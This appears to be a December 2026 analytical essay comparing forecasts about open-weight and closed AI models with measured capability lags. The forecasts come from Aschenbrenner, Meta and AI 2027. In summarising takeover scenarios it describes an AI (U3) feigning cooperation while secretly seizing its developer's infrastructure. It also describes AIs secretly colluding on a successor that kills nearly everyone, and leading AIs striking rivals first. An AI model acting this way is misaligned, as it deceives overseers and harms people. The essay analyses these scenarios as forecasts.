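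Aschenbrenner forecast that the American laboratories would be far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets". He thought their security was so poor that China would get the most important secrets within 12 to 24 months. He wanted background checks, isolated data centres and constant monitoring of staff. He expected the US government to take charge of the most advanced research by 2027 or 2028.

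Zuckerberg also thought that spies could easily steal a model from most technology companies, but he argued for openness instead. He said that if models were closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have them, but universities and start-ups would not.

### Meta's releases after the letter

| Date | Model | How Meta released it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Downloadable weights |
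| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Downloadable weights; Meta announced a larger model, Behemoth, but held it back |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed; available on Meta's website and app, with an API for selected users |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Downloadable weights, for a model small enough to run on a laptop |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Downloadable weights, with restrictions in the licence |

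Llama 4 was the first test of Zuckerberg's prediction that Llama would lead from 2025, and it went badly. Critics accused Meta of training the model on test questions, which a Meta executive denied at the time (Fortune, 2026). In July 2025, the newsletter article *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* listed several Chinese open-weight models and reported that many were ahead of Llama 4. Meta released no other major model for a year.

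Zuckerberg's language changed too. In 2024 he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". In a July 2025 letter, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) compared the two statements, and TechCrunch took the letter as a sign of a change in policy (*Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*).

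The change came with Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. The Decoder, in *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, called it Meta's first model without open weights and reported that independent tests showed it closing the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But *Life After Llama* noted that although Muse Spark led on some health and image tests, it fell short in programming and in working as an agent. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, described it as the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs, on which the company had spent billions of dollars. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include open models.

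He kept that promise, with limits. On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, which it had distilled from the closed Muse Spark, and said it would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). In mid-October it released Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged this to be version 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, Meta had sold it as a closed model for two or three months first. By October Meta had moved on to version 1.3, and a few days before releasing Muse Spark Open it had introduced Muse Wonder, a much stronger closed model.

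Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Lambert considered it the best American open-weight model by a wide margin, but behind two Chinese ones, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Its licence is far more restrictive than that of Linux. Products using the model must display "Built with Muse", and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to deploy it in their products. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so developers can't be sure they may train other models on those outputs. This is in tension with Zuckerberg's view of distillation two months earlier, when he defended the principle that people can "learn from anything you can observe", as Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*.

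### Why Meta's incentive changed

In a 2024 letter, Zuckerberg said Meta could afford to give its models away because it did not sell access to them. By 2026 Meta wanted to sell access. A Bloomberg article reprinted by Jewish World Review described the new models as ones Meta could keep proprietary and charge for, and suggested that Llama was heading for retirement. The letter had never ruled this out, because its argument depended on a business model that Meta could change.

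Safety may also have been a motive, since Zuckerberg gave it as his reason for caution in 2025, and Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra training against misuse. As with GPT-3, the decision to withhold the weights doesn't by itself show which motive mattered more. The order of events slightly suggests that revenue mattered more. Meta published its best model while it was behind, stopped when it had a model that could compete with the leaders, and then published a version that its newer models had overtaken. Nolan saw the return to open weights partly as an attempt to regain momentum and stand out from competitors.

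Meta still seems to want to avoid depending on a rival such as OpenAI or Google, but that never required open weights, because Meta can build a good model for its own use. Meta expected openness to help by attracting outside developers who would improve Llama. When Llama fell behind, those developers could switch to another open model, and many did.

In his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg again warned against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions. But Meta was no longer publishing its strongest models, so he could not point to its practice to support his argument.

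### The first test of secrecy

Three months after Aschenbrenner's essay, OpenAI introduced o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It was the kind of advance he had described, and OpenAI did not publish the method. His forecast implied that open models would now fall well behind.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models. They divided the history of language models into three eras and combined several benchmarks typical of each into a score in which the era's best model gets 100. In the first era, Llama 2 started 35.8 points behind the closed model they compared it with. At the start of the reasoning era, the gap was 12.1 points, because DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1-preview. A revised R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI's release. They found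 that open models took about half as long to catch up in each new era. Their choice of models and tests was partly subjective, and they warned that companies can train for public benchmarks, but eight and a half months is still far less than two years.

Aschenbrenner was right that a laboratory would find a powerful new method and hide it, but the method did not stay scarce. DeepSeek found a way to train a model of the same kind and published it together with the weights, so every other developer could start from DeepSeek's account. Aschenbrenner had written as if everyone near the frontier would want to keep secrets, but one capable company that preferred to publish was enough to make the method widely available.

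The condition Aschenbrenner attached to his forecast allows him to reply that the secrets leaked, as he had feared, but nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek stole OpenAI's method. There is better documentation for the complaint about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of this in 2026. Distillation needs only the answers that a company sells to its customers, so background checks and guarded data centres would not have prevented it. It is probably not the main explanation for the open developers' progress either. Lambert (2026), *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, attributes a large part of that progress to distillation but argues that it matters less now that models learn more from practice than from another model's answers.

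Other experts made the same mistake as Aschenbrenner. Lambert, who has built open models himself, wrote in the same article that he and many other experts would have expected the gap to grow, given how much more money the three leading American laboratories had.

### The scorecard and the case against it

The essay has attracted several retrospectives. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, from May 2026, found his forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. In June, Edison (2026) graded eight of his predictions in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a post drafted with considerable help from an AI model. Edison rated three predictions on track, two open and two too early to judge. The only one marked "Wrong" was the prediction that open source would fade while secret algorithms gave the United States a durable advantage. Edison estimated that open-weight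 models such as DeepSeek V4 were about three to six months behind the best closed models and cost a fraction of the price.

"Fade" overstates Aschenbrenner's forecast, since he expected open models to remain important but lag by a couple of years. Correcting this does not change the grade. On his own trend, a five-month lag means about 2.6 times less effective compute, compared with 100 times less for a two-year lag.

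Edison promised to change the grade back to "Open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. This commitment is useful but slow to test, because a five-month lag would take at least 13 months to reach 18, even if open models made no progress. It also needs a definition of "generation", because OpenAI and Anthropic have lately released a new model every 51 days on average, by Cloutier and colleagues' count. A gap that opened in 2028 would come too late for Aschenbrenner's forecast that divergence would arrive within a couple of years, though it would fit his looser claim that open source matters less as AGI approaches.

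One commenter on the scorecard agreed that the prediction was wrong but not that it was clearly wrong. The commenter argued that open models were still far behind and that investors would not put so much money into closed laboratories if they saw no lasting competitive advantage. Edison replied with a different claim, which is also right: a company can profit from being first even if everyone else gets the same capability a few months later.

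| Claim | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Zuckerberg* | | |
| From 2025 Llama models will be the most advanced in the industry | Llama 4 fell behind, and Meta replaced the family with Muse | Failed |
| Open models are closing the gap | The lag fell from 16 months for GPT-4 to about four to six months in early 2026 | Held |
| Most developers will mainly use open models | Developers use both kinds heavily | Mixed; no date |
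| *Aschenbrenner* | | |
| Narrow reading: the frontier stays with a few closed developers | Every leading model is closed | Held so far |
| Broad reading: open models fall much further behind within a couple of years | They came closer | Failed |

The verdict on developers is mixed because use and revenue support different conclusions. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The dates don't match and the comparison leaves out ChatGPT, but open models clearly do a very large share of the work. The closed laboratories' sales had also multiplied.

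Edison graded the broad reading because Aschenbrenner's policies depended on it, and that seems the right choice. Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the laboratories to deny China a capability, but if a similar model can be downloaded within months, secrecy only delays China's access to it.

Edison also suggested that cheap, widely available AI weakens the case for an arms race. Aschenbrenner's reasoning implies the opposite. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that a two-year lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe, that a two-month lead would leave none, and that a lead of even months might decide a war. A lag of four to six months is much closer to two months than to two years. The leaders' real advantage may be somewhat larger than release dates suggest, since OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training before releasing it, but it is unlikely to be two years. The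 failure of his forecast therefore makes his worry more pressing, at least for anyone who shares his view of how fast AI will improve as it approaches superintelligence.

### The Chinese companies

After Llama 4, the companies that kept open models near the frontier were mostly Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM) all released strong ones. Lambert estimated in October 2026 that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one if not for Muse Spark Open and a new model from the American start-up Reflection.

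Neither author foresaw this. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg described China as a country that might obtain American models. Two years later he presented Chinese open models as the main competition, opposed restricting access to them, and asked Washington to remove obstacles for American developers. Aschenbrenner thought Chinese models were at best equal to those of second-tier American labs and were often "mere ripoffs" of American open releases. His example was Yi-34B, whose design was almost the same as Llama 2's.

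Yet Aschenbrenner insisted that China could catch up by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He treated this as a matter of national competition and espionage, separate from open source. If he had asked what Chinese companies would do with good models, his warning about China would have given him reason to doubt his forecast about open models.

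Zuckerberg's account of how open models improve describes China fairly well. Lambert explained in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories build on one another's published work. Qwen has also replaced Llama as the model that researchers everywhere experiment with. Meta may still win some of those researchers back, since Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and quality, even when the Chinese models come out first.

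## 2025: AI 2027 and the dispute over leaving open models out

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, whose full version had come out the month before. A footnote in *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of that year, puts the gap at more than a month, because OpenAI probably had an internal model as good as R1 well before it launched o1. Even so, scenario writers could no longer assume that a new kind of model would stay with the company that invented it, so they now needed a reason to leave open models out of scenarios of the next few years.

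### What the scenarios assumed

Clymer (2025), in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, told the story of U3, a model that improves itself and soon automates its developer's research. Competition between companies and countries leads the developer to ignore people who worry about U3's goals. U3 pretends to cooperate while it secretly takes control of the company's infrastructure. The plot doesn't require anyone to download a model, and a critic on the forum LessWrong found no mention of open models in it. The critic's post, whose title calls such omissions "untenable", made much the same complaint about *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*.

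Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland, Alexander and others. OpenAI had hired him after his 2021 vignette, according to Astral Codex Ten, but he left in a public dispute in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. *AI 2027* gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal and invites readers to debate and counter the scenario, so it is fair to score it as a forecast.

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In early 2026 several competing public models match or beat Agent-0, OpenBrain's public model of 2025, and one of them is open-weight. OpenBrain responds by releasing the stronger Agent-1. A footnote implies that Agent-1 comes out eight months after Agent-0, so the open-weight model is at most about eight months behind Agent-1. No open model affects the plot after that. The critic wrote that the story doesn't mention open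 models at all, and may have missed this one because the story uses the term "open-weights" and not "open source".

AI 2027 also removes most of the possible sources of later open models, although it doesn't present the events that way. In the scenario, China starts merging its AI companies into a collective led by DeepCent in mid-2026. In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, and the next month China steals it. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the weights, about 2.5 terabytes, in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours.

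*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, the US president uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to shut down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five main American competitors. From August 2028, under a treaty with China, factories produce chips that can run only AIs the treaty permits. A downloaded model would not run on those chips, though people could still use older chips. In the "race" ending, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree on a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030. Open source comes up only once in either ending, as something activists talk about.

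Other writers gave open models a larger role. In "Plateau", a scenario in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* by the European think tank CFG, useful training data runs short by 2026, American investment stalls, and Europe builds on open-source work. By 2027, smaller, cheaper models run locally.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wanted AI to spread while it was still advancing. In *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025), he argued that people can defend themselves against a hostile AI unless it gets far ahead of everyone else's AI.

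| Work | Lag of open models | Who releases them | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | None stated | Nobody | One company's AI seizes control |
| *AI 2027* | At most about eight months in early 2026; none stated for later years | An unnamed competitor | OpenBrain releases a better model |
| CFG, "Plateau" | None stated | Open-source developers | Europe builds on their work |
| Buterin | Short enough for others to "somewhat" keep up | Publicly supported projects, among others | Defenders can resist the leading AI |

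### The case against the omission

The critic argued that a scenario in which open models fade away should explain why. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 were already available, and the critic thought open models were only about a year behind the best closed ones. The critic was not asking for open models to be the main storyline, and did not want governments to regulate them yet.

The critic argued that harm from an open model is harder to limit, even if the model is weaker. Leading models were already showing expert-level skill in virology. The critic asked how the world would avoid an engineered virus in the meantime if superintelligence was three years away.

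Open models also reach people these scenarios leave out. The main characters in *AI 2027* may be reckless, but most want to avoid a catastrophe. The critic worried about states such as North Korea, Iran and Russia, which might never train a frontier model but have hackers, weapons and computers they could combine with a downloaded one. Some individuals would also give an AI dangerous goals on purpose, or let it run without supervision.

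The critic's most original point is about the slowdown ending. Slowing the leading company may make it less likely to lose control of its AI, but it also lengthens the period when people have dangerous open models and there is no superintelligence to help stop them. A scenario without open models can't show this tradeoff.

### Kokotajlo's replies

*AI 2027* did not discuss open models, and the omission could be read in several ways. Kokotajlo's replies in the comments narrowed these down. He expected open models to exist but not to change the outcome, and he had little space. He also said twice that he was not confident.

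He wrote that nobody in the scenario makes a "super virus" before 2028 because open-weight models are not good enough to do it alone. They could help people make one, but he thought very few groups wanted to. He said he would worry much more if someone showed him, for example, ten groups that wanted to and lacked only the knowledge a language model could provide.

The number of groups matters a great deal. Suppose a downloadable model gives each group an independent 5 per cent chance of success per year. With *n* groups, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is

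1 − 0.95ⁿ

That is 5 per cent for one group and about 40 per cent for ten. The critic did not name any groups and moved on to later years, so this part of the argument remained unresolved. Kokotajlo had the stronger argument on another of the critic's examples, the assassination of politicians by drone. An assassin can fly a drone by hand, and the AI that fits on a drone is a tiny image-recognition model, not a language model.

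For 2028 he imagined that "some minor lab somewhere" might publish an equivalent of the best model of February 2027, though this was "not at all guaranteed", given the obvious risks and everything else that would be happening. He thought such a release would come too late to matter. He wrote that a year is already a long time in AI, and that it "means irrelevance" during an intelligence explosion, when AIs rapidly build better AIs. He expected that by then the leading companies would have superintelligences working in the economy and the armed forces, and that these would probably find any terrorists who were building a weapon.

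The critic asked for surveys or papers to support this. Kokotajlo cited his team's own research on how quickly AI might improve, and said he would not trust a survey because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the subject. That is a weak answer, but he was open about what his claim depended on.

### Would a frightening model become harmless in a year?

The critic's best question was how an AI could terrify its developers in 2027 but not merit a mention in 2028, when anyone might be able to download an equivalent model. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's model Safer-3 can plan the creation of mirror life in February 2028. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, and it would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models lagged by one year, one could produce the same plans in February 2029.

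Part of Kokotajlo's answer follows from the scenario's numbers. OpenBrain's AIs triple the speed of its algorithmic research in January 2027 and make it about fifty times faster by September. At that speed, OpenBrain makes roughly a year of ordinary progress in a week. If a competitor's AIs speed up its research only tenfold, the competitor needs five weeks to repeat what OpenBrain does in one, and the gap keeps growing. A year-old model would be unable to compete with the newest one.

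But someone who wants to make a virus doesn't have to defeat the newest model. Instructions that work in 2027 will work just as well in 2028, so the danger falls only if defences improve. Kokotajlo's answer therefore works only if superintelligences are protecting people before the open model appears. The scenario gives dates for both, which we can compare using the critic's one-year lag and the roughly five-month lag researchers measured in early 2026.

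| Closed model in *AI 2027* | Date | Open equal after 12 months | Open equal after 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2, which could perhaps survive and copy itself if it escaped | January 2027 | January 2028 | June 2027 |
| Agent-3-mini, which could help amateurs design a bioweapon | July 2027 | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| Safer-3, which can plan mirror life | February 2028 | February 2029 | July 2028 |

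OpenBrain releases a superintelligence to the public in May 2028 in one ending and around the middle of the year in the other. With a lag of a year, an open equal of Agent-3-mini would arrive at about the same time or slightly later, as Kokotajlo's argument requires. With a lag of five months, it would arrive about half a year before the superintelligence. The shorter lag is a problem for his argument because, in the story, the US government believes that terrorists with Agent-3-mini's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The only things that keep terrorists from getting much use out of the model are that it refuses dangerous requests and runs on OpenBrain's servers, and an open version would have neither protection.

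Kokotajlo could reply that the lag would grow beyond five months once OpenBrain's research sped up. He may be right, since open developers might not have AIs that accelerate their work as much. But OpenBrain sells access to Agent-3-mini, so open developers could train on its answers, and copying a known result usually takes less effort than discovering it. AI 2027 needed to explain how these two effects balance, but it doesn't address the question.

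In the race ending, the superintelligences that would catch the terrorists are also planning to take over the world. They would still have reason to stop anyone who might disrupt their plans, so open models might indeed make no difference to the outcome. Kokotajlo said the leading AIs would realistically carry out first strikes against rival companies and terrorist groups that posed a real threat, but that this "didn't seem worth talking about". Readers deciding whether to publish a powerful open model would surely want to know that people could be attacked for running it.

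### Open models on the defending side

The critic treated open models mainly as a danger, while Buterin thought the absence of strong competitors was a bigger problem. He pointed out that even in AI 2027's race ending, most diseases have cures by 2029, yet ordinary people seem to have no better protection against a biological attack than they have today. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and air filters in buildings.

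He estimated that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these give a factor of 18, near the top of his range of 10 to 20. He thought this would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. He also expected software developers to find nearly every serious bug before attackers could, if everyone had access to the best bug-finding tools. To resist manipulation, he thought people would need an AI that ran on their own devices and acted in their interests.

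For these reasons, Buterin thought an "open source bad" attitude was becoming riskier. But he also wanted to slow the development of superintelligence, and he did not think openness justified speeding up frontier AI development.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with Buterin about the attitude to open source and about the danger of assuming that the only way forward was to build a single dominant AI and make sure it was safe. But he thought that during an intelligence explosion, even a six-month lead would probably be too much for defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one would also need an AI that was really on humanity's side, and he expected making one to take more than three months.

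The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a delay of six months seemed acceptable, since an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. His argument is reasonable, but physical defences such as air filters also take time to install. A defender who needs millions of filters may benefit more from starting early than from having a clever AI.

A harder objection for Buterin to answer came from Kokotajlo, who noted that nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to its user, so a model on someone's own computer would not be loyal either. The researcher Abram Demski added that even hundreds of companies might give their AIs similar faults by training them with similar methods and data. Publishing weights lets more people own and study a model, but it does not correct a fault that every developer has missed. Buterin's plan therefore needs progress in making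 AI trustworthy as well as wide access to AI.

### What had happened by December 2026

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on what they could measure had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. They had expected OpenBrain's competitors to be 3 to 9 months behind, but the top American companies were only about 0 to 2 months apart. They did not grade anything about open models, because the scenario's sentence about an open-weight model is set in early 2026.

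That sentence turned out to be right. Open-weight models were about four to six months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, within the eight months the scenario implies.

The grading also has consequences for Kokotajlo's replies that he and Lifland did not discuss. They found that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had predicted, while its ability to help with biological weapons seemed on track. As evidence of the latter, they cited OpenAI and Anthropic raising the risk level they assign to their models' biological abilities. Both did so as a precaution, which doesn't prove that their models could help someone cause a disaster. But if dangerous abilities arrive on time and the intelligence explosion comes late, open models have longer to matter. Adjusting for the slower pace moved the explosion from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's central estimate for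 the full automation of coding was 2029. On those dates, his argument that open models would be irrelevant would not yet apply in 2028, and the world's safety would depend for longer on few people wanting to make a virus.

This is close to the critic's point about a slowdown, except that here nobody has to choose to slow down.

| Claim | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: an open-weight model matches OpenBrain's 2025 public model in early 2026 | Open-weight models were four to six months behind | Held |
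| *AI 2027*: the leader's competitors are 3 to 9 months behind in late 2025 | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart | Failed |
| *AI 2027*: China begins to merge its AI companies in mid-2026 | Chinese companies were still publishing competing models in the autumn | Failed, on public evidence |
| *AI 2027*: China steals the leading American model in February 2027 | The date is two months away | Not yet due |
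| Kokotajlo: nobody makes a super virus before 2028 | No such virus is publicly known | Held so far |
| Kokotajlo: a year's lag means irrelevance in an intelligence explosion | The claim concerns conditions that his scenario places in 2027 and 2028 | Not yet due |
| The critic: open models will not fade away | They are closer to the frontier than the critic assumed | Held so far |
| The critic: Meta will keep releasing its models as the risks grow | It kept its best models closed from April 2026 but later released others | Mixed |

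The absence of a virus made with an open model doesn't show which of Kokotajlo's reasons was correct. Open models may be too weak, few people may want to use them to make one, or those who tried may have failed at lab work that no chatbot can do for them. These explanations lead to different expectations for 2027, because models will improve but the number of people who want to make a virus may not change.

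The critic misjudged Meta by attributing its open releases to ideology, when they depended at least as much on its business interests. The investor Toews (2025) had predicted that Meta would start charging for Llama in 2025, and he marked himself wrong in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*. A few months later, Meta's closed model Muse Spark appeared. Being wrong about Meta did little to weaken the critic's case, because Chinese companies supplied the open models instead.

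Kokotajlo's remark that a dangerous release was "not at all guaranteed" remains true, but it is hard to rely on, because every capable developer would have to hold back and governments might struggle to make them. A commenter under the LessWrong critique explained why reasoning models had come as a shock. Training a bigger model takes a large, expensive data centre, which a government can find, but it turned out that developers could add reasoning to an existing model cheaply. One team spent about $4,500 to make a tiny model competitive with leading ones at high-school mathematics, although it was terrible at everything else. If the next important advance is equally cheap, a state that watches only the largest data centres will miss it.

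Another commenter asked what would happen to the economy if models as good as OpenAI's o4 were free to download, and doubted that stock markets, venture capital or democracy could survive in their current form. Open-weight models had reached about that level by early 2026, and all three still existed at the end of the year. The commenter gave no date, so the forecast could still come true, but free access to a strong model did not cause such an upheaval within months.

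### Scenarios published in 2026

In its scenarios of June 2026, the British government explains why open models catch up in one future and fall behind in another, which is what the critic had asked for. Because these assumptions are stated, readers can dispute them.

Other forecasters were still more concerned with rivalry and theft. In January the AI Futures Project published a scenario by Steven Veld in which superhuman AIs compete for control, whereas *AI 2027* had a single dominant company. The annual State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes an AI-led cyberattack that steals a closed model's complete weights. *AI 2027* has a similar theft in February 2027, but human spies do much of the work and China keeps the weights for itself. If real thieves posted the weights online, as someone did with LLaMA's in 2023, a frontier model would become open-weight with no lag.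 Neither Kokotajlo nor his critic allowed for that in their argument about a year's delay.

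## 2024 to 2026: the predicted and the measured lag

Aschenbrenner expected open models to trail closed ones by a couple of years, and the LessWrong critic of *AI 2027* assumed a lag of about one year. Epoch AI published its first measurement of the gap in November 2024, after the first forecast and before the second. Ben Cottier led the research. He had found two years earlier that Meta took 23 months to replicate GPT-3.

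### Epoch AI's estimate of a year

Cottier's team analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018, Time reported, and concluded that the best open-weight model performed like the best closed models of about a year before. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had matched the first version of GPT-4 after about 16 months. The team compared the models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They also compared the computing used to train each model, because more computing had usually meant more capability, though better algorithms sometimes let an open model do as well with less.

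The researchers thought this lag gave governments and laboratories time to examine new capabilities before anyone could download them. Elizabeth Seger, by then at the think tank Demos, told Time that if the gap widened, regulators could concentrate on closed laboratories, where anything dangerous would appear first. If it narrowed, she said, they would have to decide how to regulate open developers, who have no central body to answer for them. Time added that the gap could shrink if Meta released Llama 4 openly, as most people expected it to.

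Meta did so in April 2025, but DeepSeek had already narrowed the gap. A one-year lag after OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, would have meant an equally capable open model in September 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka counted 130 days between o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1. Llama 4 Maverick came out nearly seven months after o1-preview and still scored slightly below it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in Epoch AI's October 2025 calculation. An updated DeepSeek model from March 2025 already scored above both.

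### One model, three lags

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged about 3.5 months since January 2023. That period overlaps with the one in the first study, and the new average even includes the wait for an open model to match GPT-4, which Epoch AI now put at about 14 months. Llama 3.1 405B is an example of how estimates of a year and of a few months can both be right.

| Question about Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
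|---|---|---|
| How long had people waited for an open equal of GPT-4? | GPT-4, March 2023 | 16 months |
| When did a closed model first score as high as Llama did? | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 71 days |
| Was the best closed model clearly better? | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | None |

The 16-month figure comes from Epoch AI's first study and the 71-day figure from Raschka. The last answer comes from a later study, in which Epoch AI rated Llama on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

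The lag depends on the score *s* at which one measures it. Strong open-weight models were rare in 2023 and early 2024, so a single release could pass many levels at once, some more than a year old and others only weeks old. A method that counts every level therefore gives a longer lag than one that counts only the highest level reached. The longer figure is more relevant to someone asking when today's best capability will be free to download, because a new closed model may also go unmatched until the next big open release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found a similar wait of more than a year for open models to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems.

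### What others measured

By 2026 governments were measuring the gap too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI, had begun testing Chinese models in 2025. NIST, its parent agency, reported that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones, and CAISI found the same of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. To turn such results into a number of months, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

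*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from the test results, then rescales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by about ten. In its April 2026 test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time. The American model with the closest score to V4 Pro's was GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

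Mozilla instead used the length of the tasks that models can complete. The evaluator METR estimates how long a task takes a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla calculated that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and that the closed leader could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the open leader could. The lag is the time closed models needed to grow by that factor:

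5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Other groups looked at particular skills. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute published its first comparison of hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Its page *Open-weight models* also lists a study that tests reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

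| Date | Measured by | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI | Benchmarks and training computing since 2018 | About 12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over the scores reached since January 2023 | 3.5 months (90 per cent interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over each day from 1 January to 28 May | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
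| Mid-2026 | LessWrong analysis | Every score threshold on 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
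| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on the cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days (3.1 months) |

Artificial Analysis is a company that tests models and publishes composite scores. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to a closed model about six months older and similar in hacking to one about four months older.

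Every measurement after the first puts the lag between about 3 and 10 months, but the measurements show different trends. In yaroslavvb's figures, the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024 and then fell. In the LessWrong analysis, it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI's average rose by half a month, to 4 months, between its second and third studies. This is very weak evidence that the gap grew, because Epoch AI had switched from averaging over scores to averaging over days, and 4 months is well inside the second study's interval.

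### Kimi K3.1 Pro from November to December

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the index Raschka used, a level that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher. Another 29 days had passed, and the best open-weight model was now

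64 + 29 = 93 days

behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro hadn't got worse. The count grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, then drops suddenly, so a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw.

A researcher could honestly report this model's lag as 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December, or an average of 78.5 days over the period. Epoch AI's May 2026 study gives an average over time, and yaroslavvb's gives the lag at release. For the same models, the average will usually be longer because it includes the days after release, while the lag grows.

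A new open-weight model shortens the lag only if it is better than the best existing one. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December. It scored 323, below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the overall lag kept growing. But Ergo became the best American open-weight model, 175 days behind the frontier at release. For an organisation that can't use Chinese models, the lag in early December was almost six months, nearly twice as long as for everyone else. People who want to run a model on a home computer may wait longer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

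### Why the results differ

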